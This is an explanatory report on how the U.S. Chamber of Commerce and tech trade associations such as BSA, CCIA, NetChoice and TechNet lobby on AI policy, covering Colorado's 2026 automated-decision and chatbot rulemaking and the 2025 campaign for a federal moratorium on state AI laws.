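# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and tech trade groups on AI policy

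## The Chamber, the six other associations and how they act together

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest general business lobby in the United States. It is a trade association, a group that member companies fund to lobby, and often to sue, on their behalf. Since 2023 the Chamber has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy alongside six other national associations: BSA (the Business Software Alliance), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, TechNet, the Business Roundtable and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). They lobby on state and city AI bills, campaign for Congress to override state AI laws, and press for their own versions of possible federal AI rules. They do some of this work together, but much of it separately.

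### The Chamber

The Chamber is a federation made up of a national body, state and local chambers, and industry associations, each with its own members. It represents "more than 3 million businesses of all sizes, sectors, and regions", according to the profile in CUInsight's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*. That figure presumably includes businesses that are not members of the national body, such as a hardware shop that pays dues only to its town's chamber.

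The local chambers are useful in lobbying. In June 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to the Senate's two party leaders to support a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. Chambers from 44 states also signed, including those of Opelika, Alabama, and Casper, Wyoming, so most senators had a signatory from their own state.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce runs its AI work through the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), under senior vice president Jordan Crenshaw. According to the Chamber's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, C_TEC covers "every business sector". The research featured there is about the AI industry's customers, and it reports that almost 60% of small businesses say they use AI, more than double the share in 2023. In its review of 2025, the Chamber also took credit for a report "proving" that a patchwork of AI rules would hurt 77% of the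 small businesses that use the technology, though that figure is a forecast. The Chamber also has a litigation arm, the Litigation Center, which it credits with having "reined in federal regulators".

### The six other associations

BSA represents companies that sell enterprise software, meaning programs for other companies. When BSA (2026) wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in July, it listed 44 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon are not on the list. BSA told the committee that it does policy advocacy in more than 20 markets and did not mention lawsuits.

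NetChoice represents online businesses and sues more readily than most trade groups. In a court brief filed jointly with CCIA (2023), it named Meta, YouTube and Etsy among its members. The timeline in NetChoice's *About Us* lists suits against Maine over a law on minors' use of online services, against six states over internet sales taxes, and against Maryland over a digital tax. More recently, courts have blocked age-verification laws that NetChoice challenged in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana.

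CCIA, founded in 1972, represents communications firms as well as internet companies. Executives from Google, Amazon and Apple sit on its board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. It too goes to court, through its Litigation Center for the Connected Economy. CCIA and NetChoice challenged Florida's and Texas's laws on how social media platforms moderate content, and both cases reached the Supreme Court.

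TechNet is a network of technology chief executives and senior executives from more than 100 companies. TechNet's *We are the Voice of American Innovation* lists ten offices, seven of them in state capitals, so the group is well placed to work on state bills. TechNet has announced OpenAI, Scale AI and Anthropic as members. In 2023 it joined a friend-of-the-court brief, which outside parties file to support one side, backing NetChoice in the Florida and Texas cases. Chamber of Progress (2023), a tech industry group with no tie to the U.S. Chamber, led the brief.

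The Business Roundtable is an association of more than 200 chief executives of large companies. In its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, filed with the White House science office in late 2025, the Roundtable says its members' companies support one in four American jobs. AI developers including Google have belonged to it. The Roundtable also litigates. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), it and the Chamber persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a rule on shareholders' nominees for company boards.

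CTA represents the consumer electronics industry and runs the annual CES trade show. In a letter to the Senate leaders (CTA, 2025), its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, wrote that more than 80% of CTA's members are small businesses. He did not name any AI company as a member. CTA joined the 2023 brief for NetChoice.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) often sign the same documents as the seven groups, though neither is one of them.

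### Overlapping membership

Google has been represented in at least five of the seven associations. Its executives sit on CCIA's board and TechNet's council of executives, and its subsidiary YouTube was a NetChoice member in 2023. Google also reported in its *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) that it belonged to both the Chamber and the Business Roundtable. The evidence comes from different years, so Google may not have been represented in all five at once.

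OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024 (BSA, 2024), and TechNet has also announced it as a member. Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, is on BSA's member list and joined TechNet in October 2024. Microsoft belongs to BSA and pays dues to the Chamber. Microsoft's *FY24 Trade Association Memberships* lists the Chamber in the $500,000 to $999,999 band.

Four associations that sign the same letter have overlapping memberships, so a reader who adds up the workers or revenue each claims to represent will count Google and Amazon several times.

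Companies join these groups for support on Capitol Hill and to fight off bills they dislike, as Axios (2024) put it when Cohere joined TechNet. But an association will sometimes lobby against a member's view. Anthropic quit ITI in September 2026 for this reason. ITI had asked the armed services committees to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defense bill, and Anthropic supported all three, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI said it was following the "broad consensus position" of its members. Six months earlier, ITI had supported Anthropic in court in another matter.

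Most disagreements among members probably never lead to a resignation, and outsiders do not see them. When NetChoice (2026) sent comments to Colorado's attorney general in July, its policy director noted under his signature that they did not necessarily represent the views of all members. An association's letter is good evidence of what the association asked for, but weaker evidence of what any one company wants.

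### Developers, deployers and preemption

Membership also affects what each association asks for, because AI laws tend to treat developers, the companies that build an AI system, differently from deployers, the companies that use one on customers, workers or the public. If a bank buys a hiring tool that scores job applicants, the software vendor is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

The Chamber and the Business Roundtable speak mostly for companies that buy AI, like the bank. Five other national groups signed the Chamber's June 2025 letter, including the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, whose members are far more likely to buy AI than to sell it. The Roundtable's White House filing addressed two problems that banks face. It asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that its guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, and asked financial regulators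 to exempt AI summaries of phone calls from their information requests. The other five associations speak mostly for companies that sell AI, like the vendor.

The division is rough. BSA's list includes the accounting firm EY, Google has belonged to groups on both sides, and NetChoice told Colorado that its members "build, deploy, and integrate" the technologies at issue. The division still helps explain why the associations argue so much about who should carry which duty. BSA wants each company to answer only for what it can see and control. The developer would answer for a model's design and training, the deployer for its use in the real world, and an "integrator" in between for changes made when the model goes into a larger system.

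NetChoice made a related request about Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. It asked that the maker of a general-purpose product not count as a developer under the law just because a customer set the product up to make such decisions. If the bank in the example instead built its own applicant-scoring tool on top of a general chatbot, the chatbot's maker would have no duties under the developer rules on NetChoice's approach, and the bank would probably bear more of the burden. In the same comments, though, NetChoice asked for flexible rules on human review and a single notice to consumers, both of which would help the bank.

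Builders and users have more in common on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Suppose one of the bank's two states requires it to tell applicants that software scored them, and the other also requires a human to review every rejection. The bank must run two procedures or apply the stricter one in both states. If Congress required only the notice and preempted state law on the subject, the bank would give notice in both states and would no longer have to provide human review in either.

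Under floor preemption, by contrast, Congress sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force. If the federal floor required notice, the second state could still require human review, and the bank would again need two procedures. A floor therefore does little for a company that objects to differences among state laws.

The Chamber, BSA, CTA and the Business Roundtable all call that variety a "patchwork" in their letters. The Roundtable supports "broad federal preemption", while BSA wants one national standard that covers both the development and the use of AI and displaces the corresponding state duties. Neither group is asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

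### Forms of joint action

The associations act together in four main ways. In a coalition letter, several organizations sign one text and send it to lawmakers or officials. In parallel filings, each sends its own text on the same bill or rule. They can also let a bill's sponsor list them as endorsers. Finally, they can sue or file a friend-of-the-court brief.

The groups that sign joint documents can change even within a single dispute. In February 2026, after a disagreement over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. On March 4, BSA, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet sent the White House a joint letter of concern, which CCIA (2026) announced. Nine days later, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet, joined by ITI but not BSA, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a court order,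 under the collective name Industry Trade Associations (2026). The Chamber signed neither document. The four groups told the court that the government had skipped the procedures on which all its contractors rely, and that they were not defending Anthropic's position on the contract. Members that compete with Anthropic could accept this argument.

BSA's absence from the brief does not establish its position, since an association may be missing because it disagrees, because nobody asked it, because its members could not agree in time, or because it had already written separately.

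In the summer of 2025, the Chamber had support from the technology industry that its own letter did not show. None of the six other associations signed its June 9 letter to two Senate leaders in favor of the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but on June 24 CTA sent the same leaders its own letter with the same request. CTA, NetChoice and TechNet also appear with the Chamber in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, an undated document that seems to belong to the same campaign.

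BSA, CCIA and the Business Roundtable are on neither the Chamber's letter nor the committee's list, and the two documents don't show why. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations while they test AI products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* and the bill has 25 entries, including the Chamber, NetChoice and TechNet but not the Roundtable. The Roundtable's absence from this list doesn't mean it opposed such waivers, because in its White House filing it asked for regulatory "sandboxes" with similar ones.

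A name's presence on a list of supporters also needs careful interpretation. The committee's list on state AI laws has 41 entries, but Google and Meta appear both individually and through associations, while "nearly 200 state and local Chambers of Commerce" share one line. Supporters may also like different parts of a proposal. The provision before the Senate that summer combined limits on state AI laws with $500 million for a state AI program. ITI endorsed the money and a "predictable national framework" in its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. On the same page, CTA explicitly asked senators to preserve the moratorium.

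## State and city AI bills: joint letters and separate filings

On July 13, 2026, the Chamber, BSA, NetChoice and CCIA sent separate comments to Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who was preparing rules for a new state law on automated decisions and had published a list of questions. The four groups asked for many of the same things, and two of them used some of the same sentences.

### The 2024 and 2026 laws

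In 2024, Colorado passed its first AI law, SB 24-205, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The state never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law does not require risk-management programs or impact assessments and imposes no duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*.

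The remaining duties, summarized in the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), mostly concern disclosure. A developer must give documentation to the companies that deploy its tool. A deployer must tell people that it uses the tool and, if a decision goes against someone, explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. That person can then see and correct the personal data behind the decision and ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

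The legislature also passed a chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in May 2026, and the attorney general decided to write rules for both laws together. His office published a draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. All four associations wanted the rules to interpret this test narrowly. BSA and CCIA pointed to California, whose rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

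They proposed different tests. NetChoice would count an output only if the decision-maker "substantially relies on it", and suggested asking whether the outcome would plausibly have differed without it. The Business Software Alliance, in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), asked for a focus on factors that people actually rely on and that change the result, so ranking or scoring someone would not be enough by itself. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) gives two contrasting examples. Software has material influence if an employer interviews only the applicants the software ranks highest, but not if it drafts an interview summary that the manager reviews afresh beside her own notes.

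The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's test was probably the easiest for a deployer to meet. Its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) argued that a decision should fall outside the law if a person reviews the output and exercises independent judgment, even if that person frequently agrees with the software. The reviewer would need the practical ability and authority to override the tool, but would not need to do so routinely.

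Suppose a recruiter follows the software's recommendation 98 times out of 100. Under the Chamber's test, the employer could point to her authority, her training and a documented review process, and a regulator would struggle to show that her judgment in those 98 cases was not really independent. Her record would matter more under CCIA's indicators, which include whether the reviewer "actually exercises discretion" and whether most outcomes would have been the same without the software.

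Three consumer groups objected to this kind of exemption in comments filed the same day: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. Their *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) argued that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision. The groups supported the law's definition of material influence and wanted "consequential decision" read more broadly, to include places in gifted programs, rankings for layoffs, eligibility for remote work and the risk scores that car insurers give drivers.

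The Chamber and CCIA wanted the law to cover fewer decisions. CCIA asked the attorney general to leave out shift assignments, scheduling and medical billing, arguing in part that too many notices about small matters would divert resources from people with serious complaints. The Chamber asked him to exclude fraud detection, routine risk-based pricing and credit underwriting where federal law already regulates them. Underwriting is how a bank decides who gets a loan, so the Chamber's exclusion could remove much of the lending that the law covers.

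The August draft offered two possible tests for material influence, and the attorney general invited the public to help choose between them, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under Standard 1, almost any influence that was more than "trifling" would count. Under Standard 2, the output would have to be a "substantial factor". The Chamber's Crenshaw (2026) backed Standard 2 in September in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, and the October draft adopted it.

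The Chamber still objected to the October draft's presumption of material influence, which applies if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said this "conflates correlation with causation", because a reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would trigger the presumption. He is right about that, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information, and the employer has the records. Without any presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the decision-maker relied on the output, using records she has never seen.

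### What developers owe deployers

BSA strongly supported the law's separate duties for developers and deployers. But the law regulates anyone who develops a "covered" tool, and a tool is covered if someone uses it to influence a consequential decision. Like NetChoice, BSA therefore asked that the maker of a general-purpose product count as a developer only if it intended the product for such decisions.

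CCIA was more specific about what evidence would show that a developer knew its product was used for consequential decisions. It would consider whether the developer's contract contemplates such decisions, whether the developer supplies templates for them, and whether it built the tool for a field such as lending. A customer's question about using the product to screen tenants would not be enough by itself.

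The Chamber largely sided with developers over deployers here, even though most of its members buy AI. It said that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for a customer's use of it, as long as the maker had disclosed the tool's capabilities and limitations and had not designed or marketed it for that use. On documentation, the Chamber asked only how specific a developer must be about the categories of training data. It did not ask that developers give deployers more documentation than the law already requires.

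The Chamber and CCIA also shared some wording. Both described a labor-forecasting system that predicts a need for 40 workers on a shift without choosing which ones, and both wanted to exclude forecasting tools that "do not identify, rank, or evaluate specific individuals". Both also addressed an exclusion for conversational AI, which applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. Both wanted a general ban in the terms of service to satisfy the policy requirement, without active monitoring, and wrote that a deployer's own configuration should not "retroactively defeat" the developer's exclusion.

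The overlap is too close to be a coincidence. The two groups may have worked from a common draft, or a company that belongs to both may have supplied the text, but neither group explains the overlap in its filing. The shared text suggests that parallel filings are not always independent evidence of what different parts of business think.

The August draft met part of BSA's request. BSA had noted that the law defines a deployer as someone who "deploys" a covered tool but never defines "deploy", and it proposed defining the word as "to use a covered ADMT". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a longer definition with much the same effect. The draft also created a new role, the "midstream developer", for a company that builds someone else's covered tool into its own covered product. A midstream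 developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and must pass it on to customers. The role resembles the "integrator" that BSA has proposed elsewhere, though BSA did not ask for one in its Colorado comments.

The draft did less to settle the dispute over general-purpose tools. Its example of a midstream developer is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers. That company must collect the documentation the law requires for any automated decision tool in its product, but the example leaves open whether the maker of the underlying model has to write any documentation.

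### Notice and explanation

NetChoice, the Chamber and CCIA all wanted one notice to be enough to tell people that a company uses automated decision-making. NetChoice would let companies put it in an existing privacy notice, and CCIA suggested that a link in a website's footer could be enough. BSA did not address the subject. The consumer groups wanted a much fuller notice describing the personal information the system assesses, the weight it gives to each characteristic and the data used to train it. CCIA argued that long or frequent notices cause "notice fatigue". The law's text supports the associations on this point, because it lets a deployer comply with a prominent public notice, including a link.

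The dispute over what companies must explain after a decision is harder to settle. The Chamber wanted a deployer to name the general type of tool, the broad categories of data and the general basis for the outcome. NetChoice asked for confirmation that companies need not reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also argued that requiring companies to disclose anything beyond "factual and uncontroversial" content would face heightened scrutiny under the First Amendment. All three groups asked the attorney general to accept the notices that lenders already send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

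The consumer groups argued that people need details in order to use their rights. Someone who doesn't know which data a landlord relied on can't tell whether the data was wrong. The groups expected businesses to call providing those details burdensome, and replied that the legislature had already amended the law significantly to ease the burden on them.

The August draft was closer to the consumer groups' position. It required a deployer to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, identify any inferences behind it and disclose any score. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's examples, a tenant learns that she must pay a larger deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. The draft also required the deployer to send the explanation by two methods if it had two ways of reaching the person.

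Crenshaw objected to nearly all of this in September. He argued that the law requires only a plain-language description at first, with further information left for a later request. He also said that a deployer would break the rules if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for a decision. In his view, this would effectively ban systems that cannot produce individual explanations. He may be right about some tools, but in lending, ECOA already requires banks to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use. The Chamber wanted ECOA notices to count as compliance.

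The most persistent dispute was over disclosing where data comes from. The law requires deployers to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data. The Chamber and CCIA read "sources" as categories of sources, such as "public records", and warned that naming data suppliers would expose trade secrets. CCIA added that people might manipulate the inputs if they knew them. The August draft required deployers to name their sources, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers, and the October draft kept that requirement.

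Crenshaw replied that the legislature would not have needed to mention categories if it had wanted every source named. His own reading has the same problem, because "sources" adds little if it only means more categories. CCIA's claim that its reading is consistent with FCRA notices is also doubtful, since the FCRA requires a lender that rejects someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. Names also help people correct errors. A tenant can ask one landlord to correct a false eviction record, but she can't stop the next landlord from buying it unless she knows which broker sold it.

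The Chamber has a better case on feasibility. The October draft assumes that a deployer knows the sources its vendors use, but the data may have passed through several companies. Crenshaw proposed requiring a deployer to identify only the source that supplied it directly.

### Human review

NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber wanted flexibility on human reviews, while BSA did not comment on when a person may demand one. NetChoice said that what is commercially reasonable should depend on cost, the number of decisions, the size of the company and the supply of qualified reviewers, and it opposed uniform deadlines. NetChoice and CCIA both said that a reviewer should not have to redo the software's analysis. CCIA also suggested that companies making very large numbers of decisions might need "proportional review mechanisms" instead of a fresh manual review of each one. The Chamber wanted businesses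 to define reasonable procedures themselves, but it accepted that a meaningful review should include documented consideration of the consumer's circumstances.

According to Crenshaw's September comments, the August draft was much stricter. The reviewer had to be protected from retaliation and could not be a subordinate of the person who made the original decision. The reviewer also could not use any automated tools in the review. The deployer had 45 days to finish the review and, where possible, had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime.

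The Chamber objected that a small firm may have nobody both qualified and senior enough to review decisions, and that a landlord who must wait 45 days may lose another tenant. It also objected to a provision that treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. It wanted the rules to say that upholding a decision does not show that the review wasn't meaningful. That seems fair, since reviewers might otherwise feel pressure to reverse sound decisions.

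The Chamber's legal argument was weaker. Crenshaw wrote that the law requires "only" a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But according to the Colorado Department of Law's summary, the reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand certain aspects of the tool, and not default to its output. A ban on all automated help may well go beyond those conditions, but some rules about the reviewer's independence would help enforce them. In October the Chamber still considered the human review rule too prescriptive.

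### Chatbots

The chatbot law requires operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is not human, and protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. Operators must also have procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and must report on those procedures each year.

NetChoice commented on the law most extensively. It wanted the law to cover companion-style services but not general productivity tools, customer service or coding assistants. It asked that operators be allowed to rely on users' stated ages unless the operators willfully disregard clear evidence to the contrary. It called the standard on emotional dependence "blatantly content-based", and courts rarely uphold laws that restrict speech for its content. It proposed a narrower test of whether a chatbot discourages a minor's real relationships, claims exclusivity or penalizes the minor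 for leaving. NetChoice also warned that counting referrals to crisis services could reward operators for referring too many people.

The Chamber's July comments on chatbots contained few proposals. When the attorney general asked what makes a method of estimating age "commercially reasonable", the Chamber recommended that he provide guidance on that question. It responded similarly to his questions about emotional dependence. By September it had some specific objections, including to a draft rule requiring chatbots either to repeat every three hours that they are AI or to keep a notice on the screen. BSA commented only on automated decisions, and CCIA discussed chatbots only as tools that the automated-decision law might cover.

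The consumer groups worried most about the chatbot law's twelve exemptions. One covers research, and EPIC, CFA and Fairplay noted that OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" at launch. Others cover education and commerce, uses that large chatbot companies also advertise. From the groups' point of view, NetChoice's request to exclude general productivity tools would make this problem worse, since teenagers can form attachments to general chatbots as well as to those sold as companions.

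### Risk assessments

BSA's Colorado comments give only modest support for the view that it is readier than the Chamber or NetChoice to accept a legal duty to assess risks. BSA supported the law's overall goals and wrote that all companies developing or using AI for consequential decisions "have responsibilities to manage AI risks". It also encouraged the attorney general to align the rules with, or point to, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide that many companies already use.

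The Chamber cited the same framework for a different purpose. It wanted companies that follow it, or comply with similar rules elsewhere, to receive a safe harbor or be presumed to comply with Colorado's law. NetChoice also asked for safe harbors but did not mention NIST.

None of the four proposed restoring the impact assessments that Colorado had just repealed. The consumer groups did, urging the attorney general to require a risk assessment before a company deploys a tool. They pointed out that California's rules and Colorado's own privacy law already require assessments in some cases. BSA supported managing risk but did not ask Colorado to make assessments compulsory. That does not prove it opposed such a requirement, since the new law did not contain one and BSA answered only three of the attorney general's questions.

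### Timing and enforcement

The rules are due to take effect with the law on January 1, 2027. In September, the Chamber asked the attorney general for either a grace period or a statement that he would use discretion in enforcement at first. His office gave the statement in the letter accompanying the October draft, saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw then argued that such a statement would not bind future decisions, and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period or, at minimum, staged deadlines.

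Other business groups, including technology and banking interests, pressed for changes on October 26, the day of the public hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Kara Williams of EPIC testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

The two sides also disagreed about when companies should get time to fix violations. The law gives a company 60 days if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Chamber wanted "knowing" and "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, which would let more companies use the 60 days. The consumer groups wanted the attorney general to rarely find that a fix is possible, arguing that by the time a landlord corrects its process, someone else has probably taken the apartment.

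## The campaign to override state AI laws

While the associations negotiated with states such as Colorado, they also asked Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all. The Chamber had started with a milder request. On November 29, 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and more than 60 state and local business groups sent an open letter to "State Leaders". They warned that a patchwork of state rules would make compliance especially hard for small businesses, and called a federal framework "the best option". They asked each state to study whether its existing laws already covered AI's harms before writing new ones, to look for uses of AI in government, and to support computer science education. They did not ask Congress to override state laws.

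### What the moratorium would have done

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a much stronger measure into President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in Tabin's *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (2025). States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after adding an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

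The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal funding, probably because Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain. It first made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. A later draft tied it to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee said in a summary that the conditions would bind a state "if - and only if" it took some of the new money. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. She wrote in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the draft would let the government cancel all $42.45 billion in existing broadband grants and reissue them with the new conditions attached. If she was right, states would have had to choose between their AI laws and their broadband money.

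Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed laws at risk, including Colorado's 2024 law, Utah's rule that some businesses must tell customers when they are talking to generative AI, city bans on rent-setting algorithms, and victims' right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes. Seventeen states also let residents opt out of profiling, in which software evaluates things like a person's finances or health. Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, conceded that some of her examples were uncertain, but the House's wording was broad enough to cover most of them.

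### The Chamber's letter to the Senate

About 180 state and local groups signed the June 9 letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supporting the moratorium, roughly three times as many as in 2023. More than 30 were from California, which had passed several of the laws at risk. The national signatories represented career colleges, wholesalers, food equipment makers, meat companies and oil producers. A few large state chambers that had signed in 2023, including California's and Kentucky's, did not sign this time, and the letter gives no reason.

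The Chamber's main argument was about cost. It wrote that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year, and that small businesses could not afford to follow so many different rules. It added that states without AI laws would suffer too, because companies would build one national product that complied with other states' laws. These two costs would not both arise in full, since a company that builds one product to the strictest standard doesn't need a separate version for each state.

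The number of bills also overstates the size of the patchwork. States enacted only 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The Transparency Coalition, a group that favors AI regulation, counted just over 70 new laws that year.

None of the figures in the Chamber's letter measures what state AI laws cost. The $15.7 trillion that AI could contribute by 2030 is a global forecast by the accounting firm PwC. The finding that 91% of small and medium businesses using AI expect it to raise their revenue comes from Salesforce, which sells AI software.

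The other two figures come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2024 survey, *Empowering Small Business*. According to the letter, 25% of small business owners were not using AI because they were "concerned about legal or compliance issues", which could include federal law or copyright. A majority also feared that other states' laws would raise their costs, but that question covered laws on privacy and technology as well as AI. CFO Dive reported that this share rose 14 points to 65% in the next survey, which puts the 2024 figure at about 51%.

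### What the other associations asked for

Only the Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) expressly asked for the full ten-year moratorium. CTA (2025) told the House speaker in May that it "enthusiastically supports" a ten-year moratorium, and in June it asked the Senate to preserve one. NetChoice urged senators to support a "temporary pause" and did not mention its length, although the provision it wanted them to keep lasted ten years. CCIA (2025) was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium" and did not mention its length either.

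TechNet supported what it called a pause on state AI "development" laws. That description was too narrow, because the moratorium also covered laws on how companies use AI, such as Colorado's. TechNet's *Get the Facts* also cited the group's own poll, in which 76% of voters supported a single national standard for AI development, as evidence that Americans wanted the pause. But the poll did not test support for the moratorium Congress was considering, which would have suspended state laws without creating a national standard.

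BSA was more reserved and did not say whether Congress should pass the pause. On June 26, BSA (2025) said the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws, and that it supported clear national standards. After the Senate vote, BSA's Aaron Cooper said 50 different state laws would make it harder for companies to adopt AI (Hilu, 2025). The Business Roundtable also supported a federal law that "avoids a patchwork of state rules" when it welcomed a White House framework in March 2026, but that does not show what it thought of the pause.

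All the groups that lobbied for the pause talked about small companies or a consistent set of rules, but not all of them mentioned China. The Chamber did not mention it in its letter. The Consumer Technology Association told the Senate that China had "unified national investment and a centralized AI strategy", and that a patchwork of state laws would leave the United States behind. NetChoice warned in its Senate statement of handing "an edge to foreign competitors like China". BSA said national competitiveness depended on widespread adoption as well as cutting-edge technology. None of them showed how much any particular state law would slow American AI companies.

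They also argued that Congress needed time. CCIA called a moratorium a "temporary coordination mechanism" that would let lawmakers and agencies write national rules. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new federal law against exploitative deepfake images, as evidence that Congress could act. But the moratorium set no deadline for a federal law, and in its letter the Chamber said only that Congress would adopt regulations "as necessary". The country could have gone ten years without either state or federal rules written for AI. By suspending the patchwork of state laws, a long pause would also have weakened one of the industry's reasons for wanting a federal law.

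### Why the letters were separate

None of the letters explains why the associations wrote separately. The Senate committee's list of supporters suggests that the Chamber, CTA, NetChoice and TechNet agreed on the basic request.

The separation may have been tactical. Critics called the moratorium a concession to "Big Tech", and CTA replied in May that only the largest companies could afford to follow 50 sets of rules. The "Big Tech" criticism is harder to make of the Meat Institute or the chamber of commerce in Dripping Springs, Texas.

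Separate letters were also normal among allies. On June 27, seven small-business groups, including U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and the National Small Business Association, sent a letter asking for the ten-year moratorium. They cited the Chamber's survey figures and an estimate that California's rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. The groups acknowledged that the estimate was for an earlier version of the rules, before California made them less burdensome. BSA may have had a more substantive reason to write separately, since it had not endorsed the moratorium, but that is also an inference.

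### The opposition and the Senate vote

State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress in May and 260 state lawmakers did so in June. The lawmakers came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. They argued that the moratorium would halt laws on subjects from consumer transparency to artists' rights and prevent states from responding to new problems as the technology developed. State privacy regulators also objected in *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter on California Privacy Protection Agency letterhead.

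Some opponents accepted preemption in principle. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, went further, writing in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that in most areas the best system would preempt state law and let state attorneys general enforce federal standards. But he thought broad preemption would be a mistake until such standards existed.

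The associations replied that many laws would still apply to AI. CTA said states could still regulate deception, discrimination and safety in "technology-neutral ways". Richards wrote that state attorneys general could enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against AI "just like any other digital tool". They had a point, since a general discrimination law can apply to a landlord who rejects tenants because of their race, whether or not software made the choice.

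However, a general law might not give people the right to opt out of profiling or require a chatbot to identify itself. TechNet said nothing in the pause would stop states from enforcing data privacy protections. That was an overstatement, because the profiling opt-outs are in state privacy laws.

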